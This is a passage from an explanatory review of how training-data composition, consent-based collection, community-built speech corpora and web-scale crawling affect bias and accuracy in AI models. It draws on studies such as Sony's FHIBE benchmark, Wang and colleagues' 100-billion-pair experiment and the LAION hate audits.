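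They used four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. Each had a yes-or-no task, such as detecting fluid around the lungs or deciding whether a comment was toxic. For each attribute, they split the data into two groups and made 11 training sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then trained the starting models further on each set.

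The table shows some of the results from retraining whole models. Each figure is the change in a group's accuracy, in percentage points, as that group's share of the training data goes from 0% to 100%. The changes are estimated with a straight-line fit and averaged over the two groups.

| Dataset | Groups | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 12.9 |
| Online comments | Mention sexual orientation or not | 9.4 |
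| Skin lesions | Male or female patient | 5.8 |
| Online comments | Mention race or not | 3.7 |
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Male or female patient | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white patient | −0.3 |

Random splits gave −1.0 for the skin lesions and 0.8 for the comments, so differences of about a point are noise. Sex made no clear difference for chest X-rays but a large one for skin lesions, so a team can't assume that balancing a dataset by sex is always necessary or always pointless.

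Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for when a group's share of the training data matters most: when the group was rare in the original data, when the model already performed poorly on it, or when its mix of correct answers was unusual. None held across all three real-world datasets, although the second and third closely fitted the results on the comments dataset.

To measure separation, they used the total variation distance between the two groups' embeddings, calculated separately for each right answer:

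distance = ½ × sum over intervals b of |share of group 1 in b − share of group 2 in b|

The distance is 0 when the groups are distributed identically and 1 when they don't overlap. The researchers proved that if the distance is at most d, changing the groups' shares can alter a group's accuracy by no more than 2d plus the change in overall accuracy. With d = 0.03 and a change of one point overall, no group's accuracy can move by more than seven points. A small distance therefore means that balance matters little, but a large one doesn't prove that it matters much. The estimates are also rough. The proof concerns the whole embedding, but the researchers measured the distance for each number in the embedding separately and took the average, which can understate the distance. With few images the estimates are too high instead, and even random halves of the skin dataset looked well separated.

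In the experiments, a group's share of the data mattered more where separation was greater, which the proof does not show. When the team retrained whole models or trained them from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, each based on at most 11 attributes. To test whether separation is the cause, they trained a chest X-ray model with a penalty for separating groups. The effect of share on accuracy fell from one percentage point to zero, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The team calls this evidence preliminary, and a less accurate model may be less sensitive to its data for reasons other than reduced separation.

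The most practical result comes from two chest X-ray models that other researchers had trained on more than a million images each. The models' embeddings differed more by type of scan than by race or gender. As the hypothesis predicts, balancing the later training data by view or procedure raised average accuracy for the groups by two to three points, while balancing it by race or gender did little. Before paying for more images, a team could measure how far apart the groups' embeddings are and spend its money where the gaps are large.

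Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse such findings to avoid investing in data from marginalised groups. Their test for race compared white patients with everyone else, and a model that treats both groups alike might still fail one group within "non-white". They also studied yes-or-no tasks and later training on thousands of items, so the results don't show how much a group's share of the data matters when pretraining a general model.

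### What the counts leave out

In every formula here, an item adds one to n_g whether it is accurate, misleading or insulting. Mislabelling is the easiest of these problems to quantify. Suppose that the web corpus in the worked example consistently mislabels some of the group's items, which raises the floor δ from 0 to 0.005, while the curated set has no such errors. With a 1% share, the web corpus now needs 17.4 million items to match the curated set, instead of 2.1 million. With a floor of 0.008, no amount of web data would be enough. If the test labels contain the same mistakes, the measured error will keep falling, so the team may not notice the problem. Rolf and colleagues argue more generally that when annotators systematically misrepresent a group, maximising accuracy on their labels serves the wrong goal.

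Correctly labelled examples can still be stereotyped, such as another photograph of a woman working as a secretary. Adding them can reduce error while increasing association bias, which a formula for error doesn't include. More data of the same kind won't correct that bias. Wang and colleagues found that scaling up to 100 billion image-text pairs had no effect on representation or association bias.

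For a group that is absent from the web, n_g stays at zero no matter how much a team crawls, and the formula gives no usable prediction. Rolf and colleagues fitted it only to groups above a minimum size, which ranged from 50 to 2,500 items depending on the dataset. Other groups are present but uncounted. Wang and colleagues, for example, left Cusco Quechua out of an experiment because their language-detection software didn't support it. To include people who are missing altogether, a team has to collect data from them directly. Rolf and colleagues caution that such targeted collection can subject people to surveillance or bypass their consent.

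## Building a small dataset by hand: what it buys and what it costs

A team can collect data directly from people with their consent, but asking properly takes time and money. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark took three years. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader recalls that her team didn't expect the work to be "that big of a deal", since it would only put into practice what ethicists already recommended.

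### Recruitment, consent and pay

Sony AI found its participants through data vendors, companies that recruit people online and pay them for small tasks. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that Sony considered ten vendors, gave six a trial and chose four. The vendors could accept only adults who passed a short English test, because all the project's documents were in English. They had to turn away residents of mainland China, of countries under United States sanctions, and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Xiang told AIhub that pictures of children would have made the dataset more diverse, but the team left them out because of questions about privacy and rights.

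The team also tried to prevent pressure on participants. Vendors could not reward people for recruiting others and could give only basic technical help with signing up. Each invitation had to state the pay range and the risks, including the chance that strangers would use the pictures for deepfakes. Sony wrote the consent form to comply with the European Union's data protection law. Xiang and colleagues report that the median payment to the people in the pictures was 12 times the applicable minimum wage.

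Sony has committed to act within 30 days when a participant withdraws. It deletes the images, replaces them with similar ones if it can, publishes a new version and emails all users asking them to delete the old one. Sony can contact users because they have to register before downloading anything. Withdrawal doesn't affect software or publications that other people have already derived from the data, a limit stated in the consent form. That limit would matter more for training data than for a test set, because deleting a picture doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

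### Who describes the pictures

Participants described themselves, so nobody had to guess their ancestry or age from a photograph. The team asked for pronouns rather than gender identity because people share pronouns in public more often, and for ancestry rather than race because racial categories differ between countries. Questions about disability and pregnancy were optional, and Sony published only the totals for those answers.

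Paid annotators labelled what anyone can see in the image, such as the outline of each body part or the position of the head. The work involved 296 annotators and 184 quality-assurance workers. If a vendor's checker disagreed with someone's description of their own hair, the checker could add a second label but could not overwrite the first. Checkers had instructions not to question pronouns. When several annotators labelled the same image, the team released each answer separately, with an anonymous annotator number and the annotator's age, pronouns and ancestry if disclosed.

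To check the labels, three specialists relabelled a random sample of 500 images. They agreed with the vendors' outlines and body points more than 90% of the time. Descriptive labels such as hairstyle and scene type were less reliable, and workers from different vendors agreed on them about 70% of the time.

### What the benchmark revealed

Xiang and colleagues used the benchmark to test existing models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and deciding whether two pictures show the same person. Models more often did best on people under 30, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and more often did worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But the pattern depended on the model. One face detector, RetinaFace, did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, while another, MTCNN, did best on a group of women of African ancestry and worst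 on a group of European men. (The researchers grouped people by pronoun.)

The detailed labels also suggested reasons for some of the gaps. RetinaFace found women's faces more reliably than men's, partly because more of the men were bald. Models that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair. Models that match two pictures of the same person were less accurate for women, whose hairstyles varied more. A developer who saw only the gap between women and men might collect more pictures of women. Xiang and colleagues suggest instead making the model less sensitive to changes in hairstyle, which would avoid gathering more data on a group that may already face too much scrutiny. These explanations rest on statistical associations, so a developer would still need to test whether the change closes the gap.

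Labels can also help when two test sets give conflicting results. Models that detect people were more accurate for darker skin on this benchmark, but more accurate for lighter skin on FACET, a test set made from other people's photographs. For one of the models, the difference was related to how many body points, such as elbows and knees, were visible. When many were visible, its accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone.

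The team also tested two general models. CLIP chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of the men and 38% of the women, as if men were the default. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, sometimes said that a person was likeable "because she is a woman". Its answers about people's occupations included "prostitute", "drug dealer" and "thief". When asked what crime a person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry. Both models are several years old, so these results show what the benchmark can detect and not how current models behave.

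Sony bans almost all training with the benchmark. Xiang told AIhub this was because the company did not want anyone to train race or gender classifiers on the labels. A developer who uses the benchmark to find a gap will therefore usually need other data to train a better model. The terms of use also forbid using the data to evaluate tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition.

### What "nuance" means in practice

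Curators often say that careful collection gives a dataset nuance. In practice, this means keeping distinctions that matter to the people in the data, even when those distinctions make the dataset harder to use.

Two curators interviewed by Zhao and colleagues complained that medical datasets usually record gender as male or female, which leaves out everyone else. Curators like them often use these categories anyway because their field expects it. The benchmark has six pronoun categories and let people write in their own answers, but it publishes those answers only as "Not Listed".

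Label quality also depends on who does the labelling. One curator needed labels for building styles in different parts of the world, and got much better ones from local annotators who knew the architecture. Someone from elsewhere might recognise a temple but not its period or tradition. This cheaper annotator's label would be accurate but less informative, so a check for errors would not reveal the loss.

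Annotators can also disagree for good reasons. Curators often settle disagreements by majority vote, which one interviewee said can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective questions. Suppose five annotators judge whether a joke is insulting. The two who belong to the group it mocks say yes, and the other three say no. If only the majority label is kept, the joke is recorded as harmless, and users of the dataset can't tell that both annotators from the mocked group objected. Keeping every answer, as Sony did, lets later users decide how to handle the disagreement. It also makes carelessness harder to rule out, since a low agreement score can mean either real disagreement or poor work. Curators told Zhao and colleagues that reviewers of academic papers tend to assume poor work.

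Finally, the makers of a small dataset can know its provenance, meaning who made each item, when, and on what terms. Sony rejected 5,855 images because of problems with their consent or copyright forms. The developers of a web-scale corpus can't make the same check, because web pages don't come with consent forms from the people they show.

### The case for learning from archives

In 2020, Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru argued that data collection should become a specialty within machine learning, with its own institutions and procedures. They proposed archives and libraries as models because these have collected records of human life for far longer than machine learning researchers have, and have developed ways of discussing consent, privacy, inclusion and power.

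Archivists write down what a collection is for and use that policy to judge whether new material belongs in it. Someone who crawls the web takes whatever the program can reach and decides afterwards what to discard. Archivists also keep one creator's records together and in their original order, because a letter is easier to understand next to the one it answers. Developers of web-scale corpora usually split a site into separate documents and mix them with millions of others, which removes most of that context.

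Some of these ideas are already in use. Research by Frances Corry, summarised in the University of Pittsburgh's *New Open-Access Article* (2026), traces dataset documentation back to archival theory. One form of this documentation is the datasheet, a standard list of questions about how a dataset was made. Hutiri and Hoag complete one for Sony's benchmark and disclose some shortcomings. For example, Sony asked for roughly equal numbers of people in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too few older people.

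Archives are not inherently fair. State archives have often preserved the records of those in power and neglected or destroyed other people's, and a written policy can exclude people as effectively as a web crawler. But a written policy gives outsiders something specific to challenge. Archivists have also learned that not every gap in a collection needs filling, because some people are missing by choice. A team that seeks out under-represented groups should be prepared for them to decline.

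### What the benchmark cost

Sony bought 28,703 images to get the 10,318 it released. Besides the images with faulty forms, it rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for breaking the project's rules. It then removed 3,848 more because it suspected that whoever submitted them was not the person shown. Those images came from 1,718 people, almost as many as the final dataset contains.

Xiang and colleagues think their ethical choices may have encouraged this fraud. Vendors offered more money for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit pictures of them. The suspicious images showed older people more often, so removing those images left the dataset less balanced. When the team searched by hand for pictures of 400 of the remaining people, it still found 14 of them online and removed them from the dataset. At that rate, a few dozen of the people it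 did not search for could also be found online. Some may have posted their own pictures, but the team cannot be sure that everyone in the dataset agreed to be in it.

The images cost about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Quality assurance, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000. The total is roughly $74 per released image, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Gadre and colleagues' strict filter selected 1.4 billion pairs from CommonPool. At $10.75 each, that many images would cost $15 billion. Pictures without people are cheaper. GeoDE's images of household objects cost $1.08 each, not including researchers' time, but 1.4 billion of them would still cost $1.5 billion.

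These sums are only a rough guide, since a repeat of the project could reuse its forms and software, but recruiting the hardest people to reach would cost more than average. Xiang told AIhub she hopes developers will learn to train on less data while collectors learn to gather more of it ethically, so the two can "meet in the middle". The benchmark doesn't show that this will happen, and its paper says that ethical collection at the scale of AI training still needs research.

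Consent also affected how the pictures looked. Participants tended to stand in the centre and close to the camera. The team compared datasets using the Vendi score, a rough estimate of how many clearly different images a collection contains. The benchmark scored 70, compared with 86 to 151 for three web-scraped datasets and 29 and 42 for two earlier ones collected with consent. Many models did better on the benchmark than on web-scraped tests, so a good score on it may overstate how well a model handles messier pictures.

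### Objections to collecting by hand

**Hand collection reaches few people.** An English test excludes most of the world. A curator told Zhao and colleagues that even without one, a team may have to give people in some regions smartphones before they can take part. Another curator wanted to cover more languages but had data only for Spanish and Arabic.

The best reply is that collectors are getting faster. *Monsoon* (Banga, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records unscripted conversations between pairs of people, screens the recordings automatically and puts the transcripts through five levels of human review. It has gathered speech in 50 languages, including 3,500 hours in each of the seven that the team analysed. With the same amount of data, the system's quality steps reduced semantic word error, a measure of transcription mistakes, by 10% to 39% compared with a conventional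 procedure. The seven collections total 24,500 hours, which is a lot for hand-reviewed speech but under 4% of the 680,000 hours used to train Whisper, the general speech model that the team adapted using these collections.

**Practical limits force curators into coarse categories.** One curator said that the ideal categories would be as fine as possible, but that time and available data ruled this out. Another used "Asia" as a single category while acknowledging how varied it is. Much of this problem is avoidable if people describe themselves, because recording a precise answer takes little more effort than recording a vague one. Sony asked for ancestry by 20 subregions, which a user can merge into five regions, whereas a single "Asia" label can't be split later. Some groups will still be too small to compare at the finer level, so some comparisons will have to use the broad categories.

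**Vendors hide what they pay and whom they employ.** One curator believed the pay on a project was fair but could not get exact figures because the vendor kept them confidential. The design of a vendor's platform prevented another curator from collecting feedback directly from workers. A large customer can make disclosure a condition of the contract, as Sony did with minimum pay rates. This helps, but the rates still came from the vendors, and a university team with a small budget has less bargaining power. An independent audit of payments would be stronger evidence.

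**Annotators bring their own biases.** One curator said that crowdworkers regularly introduce gender bias into datasets, and that a pool of annotators who don't represent everyone will produce skewed labels. Hiring a wider range of people can help, though in some countries it may be illegal to ask about the relevant characteristics. Specialists can be hard to hire at rates a project can afford. Even offering $75 or $100 an hour did not make it easy to find doctors to label X-rays and other scans. People with biases also wrote the captions on the web, and users of web data usually can't find out who wrote them. Sony's benchmark at least lets users check whether labels differ by annotators' age or ancestry, where annotators have disclosed it.

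**The collector's choices replace the community's.** This objection is harder to answer with better procedures. Sony's researchers decided which attributes to record, which language to work in and what the data was for. Participants could only accept those decisions or decline to take part. One curator described such assumptions as "stuff we swim in that we don't really realize is even there", and another called curation "a very unfair process, no matter how you do it". Consulting people helps, but the collector still decides what to do with their advice. Having members of the community run the project would answer the objection more fully.

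### Datasets that speakers build themselves

Speech suits this approach because many languages have millions of speakers but few recordings that anyone can use. Pashto, for example, has more than 60 million native speakers. Rahman and Rehman (2026), in *Pashto Common Voice*, describe how volunteers built an open collection of Pashto speech on Common Voice, a Mozilla Foundation platform where people read sentences aloud and check each other's recordings. The organisers first had to translate the website. They also extracted about 27,000 sentences from Pashto Wikipedia, but community reviewers accepted only about 5,000. People often leave out some Pashto letters online because common keyboards lack them, so a volunteer wrote sentences to cover four of the missing sounds.

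After a year, the collection had nine speakers. Over the next three months it grew to 971 on the same platform, after an organiser persuaded two journalists at the broadcaster VOA Pashto to cover the project. By September 2025 it had 147 hours of speech from 1,483 people, and volunteers had validated 82 hours. Rahman and Rehman adapted a small version of Whisper on a laptop, and the adapted model had a word error rate of 13.4% on the project's own test recordings. The published rate for the unadapted model is 99%, but it comes from a different test, so the two are not directly comparable.

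Community control did not guarantee a balanced dataset. Most contributors live outside the Pashto-speaking region, and they probably over-represent its northern dialects. About 98% of speakers gave no gender, so nobody can check whether a model trained on the recordings works equally well for women and men. The volunteers may have had good reasons for leaving the question blank, in which case their control over their own data prevents this check.

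A second project concerns Puno Quechua, which about 465,000 people speak in southern Peru. Most of them can't write it, because schools teach almost entirely in Spanish, so a chatbot that needs typed text is of little use to them. For *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua*, Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues (2026) worked with a local university and a community group to plan a speech collection covering farming, healthcare and technology. In January and February 2026, 396 volunteers registered, 151 contributed and 31 finished the campaign. The corpus has 66 hours of speech, the most for any single variety of Quechua, and people have transcribed and checked 36 of them.

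The researchers used it to adapt XLS-R, a speech model that had already learned from 128 languages. They compared the result with models from *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a project covering more than 1,600 languages, including this one. The table gives the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

| Model | Parameters | Read speech | Spontaneous speech | Radio and social media |
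|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Omnilingual ASR model tested | 7.8 billion | 26.6% | 11.1% | 23.7% |
| XLS-R adapted to Puno Quechua | 317 million | 2.1% | 3.2% | 27.4% |

On the kinds of speech in the corpus, a small model made far fewer mistakes than one with 25 times as many parameters. The small model needs about 2 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 30, so people can run it on ordinary computers. The large model did better on recordings from other sources.

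Both results need some caution. The researchers tested the two models on different samples of the corpus. They also first trained XLS-R on 65 hours of untranscribed Puno Quechua audio. That is nearly the whole corpus, so it probably included many of the test recordings. The outside test contains only 16 minutes of audio, too little to establish a lead of under four percentage points.

Some of the small dataset's success also came from large ones. People had transcribed only 5.5 hours of the spontaneous speech, so the researchers used an Omnilingual ASR model to transcribe another 30 hours automatically. Without those transcripts, the adapted model got 13.6% of words wrong on spontaneous speech, compared with 11.1% for the large model. *Omnilingual ASR* in turn trained its models partly on an earlier release of Common Voice and on recordings contributed by partners with an interest in under-served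 languages.

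## Checking whether more web data helps or harms the groups concerned

A team that can't collect enough data by hand can crawl more of the web. A larger crawl contains more captions in rare languages and more pictures of homes outside rich countries, but also more insults and stereotypes. To find out how the extra data affects a model, researchers need datasets that differ only in size, but most published datasets differ in several ways.

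### An experiment with 100 billion pairs

Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to build datasets that differ only in size. They gathered 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, about eight times as many as CommonPool has, and drew random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion pairs, so all three datasets should have the same mix of content. They used software to remove harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language.

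The team trained models similar to CLIP, in three sizes, on each dataset. Every model processed 100 billion image-text pairs, counting repeats, so training went through the largest dataset once and the smallest a hundred times. This kept the amount of computation equal across datasets and tested whether new pairs help more than repeats of old ones. A developer who can process only a few billion pairs would not get through even the 10-billion-pair dataset, and so has little reason to gather more.

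The table gives the accuracy of the middle-sized model, in per cent.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 "Western" tests | 70.8 | 72.4 | 73.1 |
| Locating Dollar Street photographs | 36.4 | 35.9 | 41.7 |
| Recognising objects in Dollar Street photographs | 49.8 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| Recognising landmarks | 49.6 | 53.6 | 54.3 |
| Matching images to Telugu captions | 3.9 | 23.3 | 30.3 |
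| Matching images to Māori captions | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Wang and colleagues call the 15 common tests Western, although a few, such as one on tissue samples, have little to do with geography. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs from homes at different income levels around the world. In the location test, the model gets ten labelled examples from each place and predicts where other photographs were taken.

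Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs made no clear difference on the Western tests (p = 0.9, so chance alone would often produce differences as large). The improvement on the tests of cultural diversity was statistically significant (p = 0.002) and was largest for identifying where a photograph was taken. A model that can do this has learned something about how places differ, but the people who live in those places are more likely to want it to recognise their belongings. On the test of recognising belongings, the middle-sized model got slightly worse with 100 billion pairs, and the other two improved by about a point or less.

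### Which gains came from the extra data

The location result is also odd. A model can't run out of new pairs in the 10-billion dataset until it has processed 10 billion examples, so the two larger datasets should give about the same results up to that point. The next table shows the 100-billion dataset's lead over the 10-billion one at different stages of training, in percentage points, averaged over the three model sizes.

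| Examples processed | Lead in locating Dollar Street photographs | Lead in matching Telugu captions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3.9 | −0.4 |
| 10 billion | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 33 billion | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 100 billion | 5.0 | 7.1 |

Most of the location lead appeared before training on either dataset began to repeat pairs. The lead was present at all three model sizes, so much of it probably comes from some difference between the datasets or training runs other than dataset size. The Telugu lead looks more like an effect of dataset size, because it began at about zero and grew as the models trained on the smaller dataset saw the same captions repeatedly.

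Languages therefore provide better evidence that a larger crawl helps groups with a small share of the web. Telugu accounts for 0.036% of the pages, or roughly 3.6 million pairs in the 10-billion dataset and 36 million in the largest one. For the largest model, average accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points for seven languages with little data, and by 1.3 points for the others. But even the largest dataset may still be too small for languages that are very rare online. Māori accounts for about 0.001% of the pages, or around a million pairs in the largest dataset, and every model still matched only about one image in a hundred to its Māori caption.

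### Stereotypes and gaps between groups

The extra data reduced neither representation bias nor association bias. The models favoured the label "male" over "female" for about 85% of random ImageNet photographs, whether they were trained on 10 billion or 100 billion pairs. This is unsurprising because the datasets have the same mix of content.

Wang and colleagues measured association bias by showing the models faces from FairFace and comparing pairs of job labels, such as "secretary" and "manager" or "nurse" and "doctor". The models linked women and men with different jobs about as strongly after training on 100 billion image-text pairs as after training on 10 billion.

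Wang and colleagues report that the larger dataset narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups (performance disparity), but their results only partly support this. The table shows the gaps in percentage points. The regional figures come from GeoDE's household objects.

| Model size | Gap by income, 10 billion | Gap by income, 100 billion | Gap by region, 10 billion | Gap by region, 100 billion |
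|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 29.9 | 29.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Middle | 29.8 | 30.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Large | 33.0 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The income gap in Dollar Street narrowed by 0.9 points for two models and widened by 0.6 for the third. These changes are small compared with the gap. With either dataset, every model recognised about a third of the objects from the poorest homes and more than 60% from the richest. The middle-sized model's accuracy on objects from the poorest homes fell from 35.7% to 33.7%.

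The regional gap narrowed for all three models, but not always mainly because the worst-served region improved. The small model improved by 0.4 points for Africa and got 0.7 points worse for Europe, so most of the narrowing came from Europe's decline. The middle-sized model improved for both regions, by 1.7 points for Africa and 0.4 for Europe.

### The same crawl cut to five billion pairs

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of keeping only the pairs that look best. They made three English datasets of 5 billion pairs each. The first was a random sample. For the second, they used CLIP to select the pairs whose text most closely matched the image, and for the third, they used a classifier they had trained to recognise matching pairs. They then trained medium-sized models on 30 billion examples from each dataset.

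| Measure | Random sample | CLIP filter | Own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 "Western" tests | 76.8% | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Locating Dollar Street photographs | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| Recognising objects in Dollar Street photographs | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Recognising landmarks | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Gender preference (points away from an even split) | 31 | 14 | 36 |

The CLIP filter raised the average score on the Western tests by about a point but lowered accuracy on every cultural test. The datasets were the same size and all in English, so neither size nor language explains the loss. The paper's own classifier lowered accuracy on landmarks and location even more than the CLIP filter did, but it gave the best results for objects in Dollar Street homes, so filtering does not harm every kind of cultural accuracy.

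The CLIP filter also reduced the preference for one gender compared with the random sample at every stage the team measured, though the size of the reduction varied a lot during training. A developer could therefore judge the filter fair or unfair depending on whether they tracked only representation bias or only landmarks. The filter also narrowed the income gap from 32.7 points to 30.1, but it lowered accuracy for both the poorest and the richest homes.

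### Hateful captions in two LAION datasets

Accuracy tests don't show how much abuse a larger crawl brings in. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) looks for abuse in captions from LAION-400M, an early release of about 400 million image-text pairs, and LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. It samples 100,000 captions from each of the datasets' files, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en.

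They ran each caption through pysentimiento, a free program that estimates three probabilities: that a text is hateful, that it targets particular people, and that it is aggressive. They counted a caption if any of the three was above a threshold, usually 0.5:

hate content rate = 100 × (captions above the threshold ÷ captions checked)

The program flagged 0.298% of captions in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. Birhane and colleagues report a relative increase of nearly 12%, which is cautious because it compares the top of the confidence interval for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the interval for the larger. The central estimates differ by 15%. At these rates, the program would flag about 1.2 million captions in all of LAION-400M and 8 million in all of LAION-2B-en.

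The number of hateful captions will normally rise as a dataset grows, but the rate need not, since a random half of a corpus has about the same rate as the whole. LAION-400M isn't a random part of LAION-2B-en. Its makers kept an image-text pair only if CLIP scored the match at least 0.30, and they lowered the minimum to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues mention two possible causes: the lower minimum and a later crawl that may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl. Their comparison can't separate either one from the effect of size.

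Size and quality may be hard to separate, because a team that has already taken the best matches from the web may have to accept worse ones to get more data. Whatever the cause, the audit shows the risk of assuming that a larger dataset has the same rate of flagged captions as a smaller one. Applying LAION-400M's rate to LAION-2B-en would have given an estimate of at most 7.1 million flagged captions, at least 800,000 too few.

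The classifier's labels are also open to doubt. One caption it flagged as aggressive was a plea for readers to tell a man to burn his trousers, and it also flagged a slogan on a T-shirt. If the larger dataset has more slogans, the rate could rise without any more hatred. Birhane and colleagues chose the classifier for its record of accuracy but knew of no research on how it handles different varieties of English. They recommend repeating the audit with other classifiers.

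Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) published an earlier and longer version of the audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, in which they also tested two models with the same architecture, one trained on each dataset. They used 597 portraits of people who had consented, been paid and stated their own race and gender. For each portrait, each model had to choose between "human being" and seven offensive labels, including "criminal", "thief" and the names of three apes.

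| Result | Trained on LAION-400M | Trained on LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 73.9% | 75.4% |
| All portraits labelled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black women labelled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Black men labelled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |

A developer who looked only at ImageNet would have seen a small improvement. The low figures for "human being" may partly reflect the label's odd wording, since few people caption a portrait with that phrase, but the wording doesn't explain why the "criminal" label became so much more common for Black men.

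Still, this result comes from a single pair of models. The public collection they came from also had two pairs of smaller models trained on the same datasets, which could have shown whether the increase was general. The model trained on LAION-2B-en had also processed about two and a half times as many examples as the other model in its pair. When Wang and colleagues held the mix of data and the amount of training constant, the biases they measured stayed about the same as the dataset grew. The sharp rise in the LAION models is therefore probably due more to how the datasets and models were made than to dataset size alone.

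### Two surveys of released models

Another way to study training data is to compare many finished models. Ghate and colleagues applied embedding association tests to 131 CLIP-type models trained on 26 datasets. Sarridis and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy for 194 models trained on 24 datasets. Most models in both surveys come from the public collection OpenCLIP, so the surveys probably overlap a good deal.

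Ghate and colleagues estimated how much each family of datasets adds to the effect size d, controlling for model size, architecture and the number of training pairs. They compared every family with Conceptual 12M, a small dataset whose makers replaced people's names with a placeholder. The effect size was 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION data. The largest increase, 0.61, was for models trained on DFN, whose makers used a neural network to select pairs that produce accurate models. Neither the number of pairs nor the number of parameters made a significant difference. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for performance tends to strengthen bias.

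But "bias" here includes associations that aren't about people. Eight of the 26 tests measure whether a model associates pleasantness more with flowers than with insects, or more with musical instruments than with weapons, so a dataset that strengthened these associations would count as more biased. They were by far the strongest associations, with an average d of 1.3 or more, compared with about 0.4 for gender, 0.2 for race and almost zero for age.

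The same tests, on flowers and instruments, account for most of the link between bias and performance. Across models, their correlations between d and average accuracy on 35 tasks ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. Among the tests about people, only one kind, on race in images, had a significant positive correlation (0.35), and two kinds of gender test had negative ones. Ghate and colleagues interpret the negative correlations as a shift towards men in more accurate models. But the average model associated pleasantness more with women than with men, so a lower d could also mean that the more accurate models were closer to neutral.

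Sarridis and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on two tests: the hair-colour task, which uses photographs of celebrities, and UrbanCars, whose subjects are cars rather than people. Its makers pasted the cars onto city or country backgrounds and added another object, such as a traffic light or a cow. A model that relies on the setting will misclassify a pickup truck beside a traffic light on a city street.

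Models trained on more pairs did better for the worst group, with a rank correlation of 0.57 for faces and 0.41 for cars. The correlations for the number of parameters were 0.48 and 0.05, so a larger model was little help on cars, where both the background and the object were misleading. Sarridis and colleagues also compared datasets of similar size. On cars, models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% for the worst group, compared with 54.1% for CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered, and they attribute the whole gap to curation.

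Their other averages make that hard to accept.

| Training dataset | Curated, according to Sarridis and colleagues | Worst group, faces | Worst group, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | Yes | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| DFN-2B | Yes | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | Yes | 84.2% | 49.7% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | No | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| DataComp-1B | Yes | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-1B | No | 52.7% | 62.0% |

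The 25-point gap on cars is almost absent on faces. DFN-2B was filtered with the same method as DFNDR-2B but scores 16 points lower on cars. DFNDR-2B was also enriched with output from existing models, so that step, or the design of the models trained on it, may account for much of the difference. MetaCLIP2-2.5B is also curated, but it does worse on cars than the unfiltered dataset. Among the datasets with about a billion pairs, curation is associated with a 28-point advantage on faces and none on cars.

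Sarridis and colleagues also examined seven sets of models that differed only in training data, with the same model family, image resolution and patch size. Larger and curated datasets tended to do better in these comparisons too. This supports their general conclusion better than the 25-point gap does, although the results still depended on the model and the test.

### How both surveys can be right

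The two surveys' results for DFN seem to conflict. In the survey by Ghate and colleagues, DFN is linked to the strongest associations. In the other survey, the larger version of DFN, DFN-5B, has the highest average for the worst group on faces, 86.2%.

These results are compatible because a model can have strong associations and still give the right answers. Suppose a model compares portraits with captions about hair colour and with lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. It could match every blond man to "blond hair", with perfect accuracy for that group, and still place pictures of young people closer to the pleasant words than pictures of old people. Filtering for captions that fit their images might even cause both results, because the model would learn more precisely both hair colour and how people on the web write about age.

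Which result matters more depends on the use. Someone sorting photographs by hair colour needs high accuracy for every group. But when someone searches a photo library for "a friendly neighbour", there is no right answer, and the model's associations could determine whose faces appear first. A team should run both kinds of test, because a good result on one does not predict a good result on the other.

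The surveys' findings also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Ghate and colleagues found that the number of training pairs had no significant effect on associations, and Wang and colleagues found the same for occupational stereotypes in a controlled experiment. Sarridis and colleagues found that more data goes with better accuracy for badly served groups. Wang and colleagues saw the same for languages such as Telugu, but not for the poorest homes.

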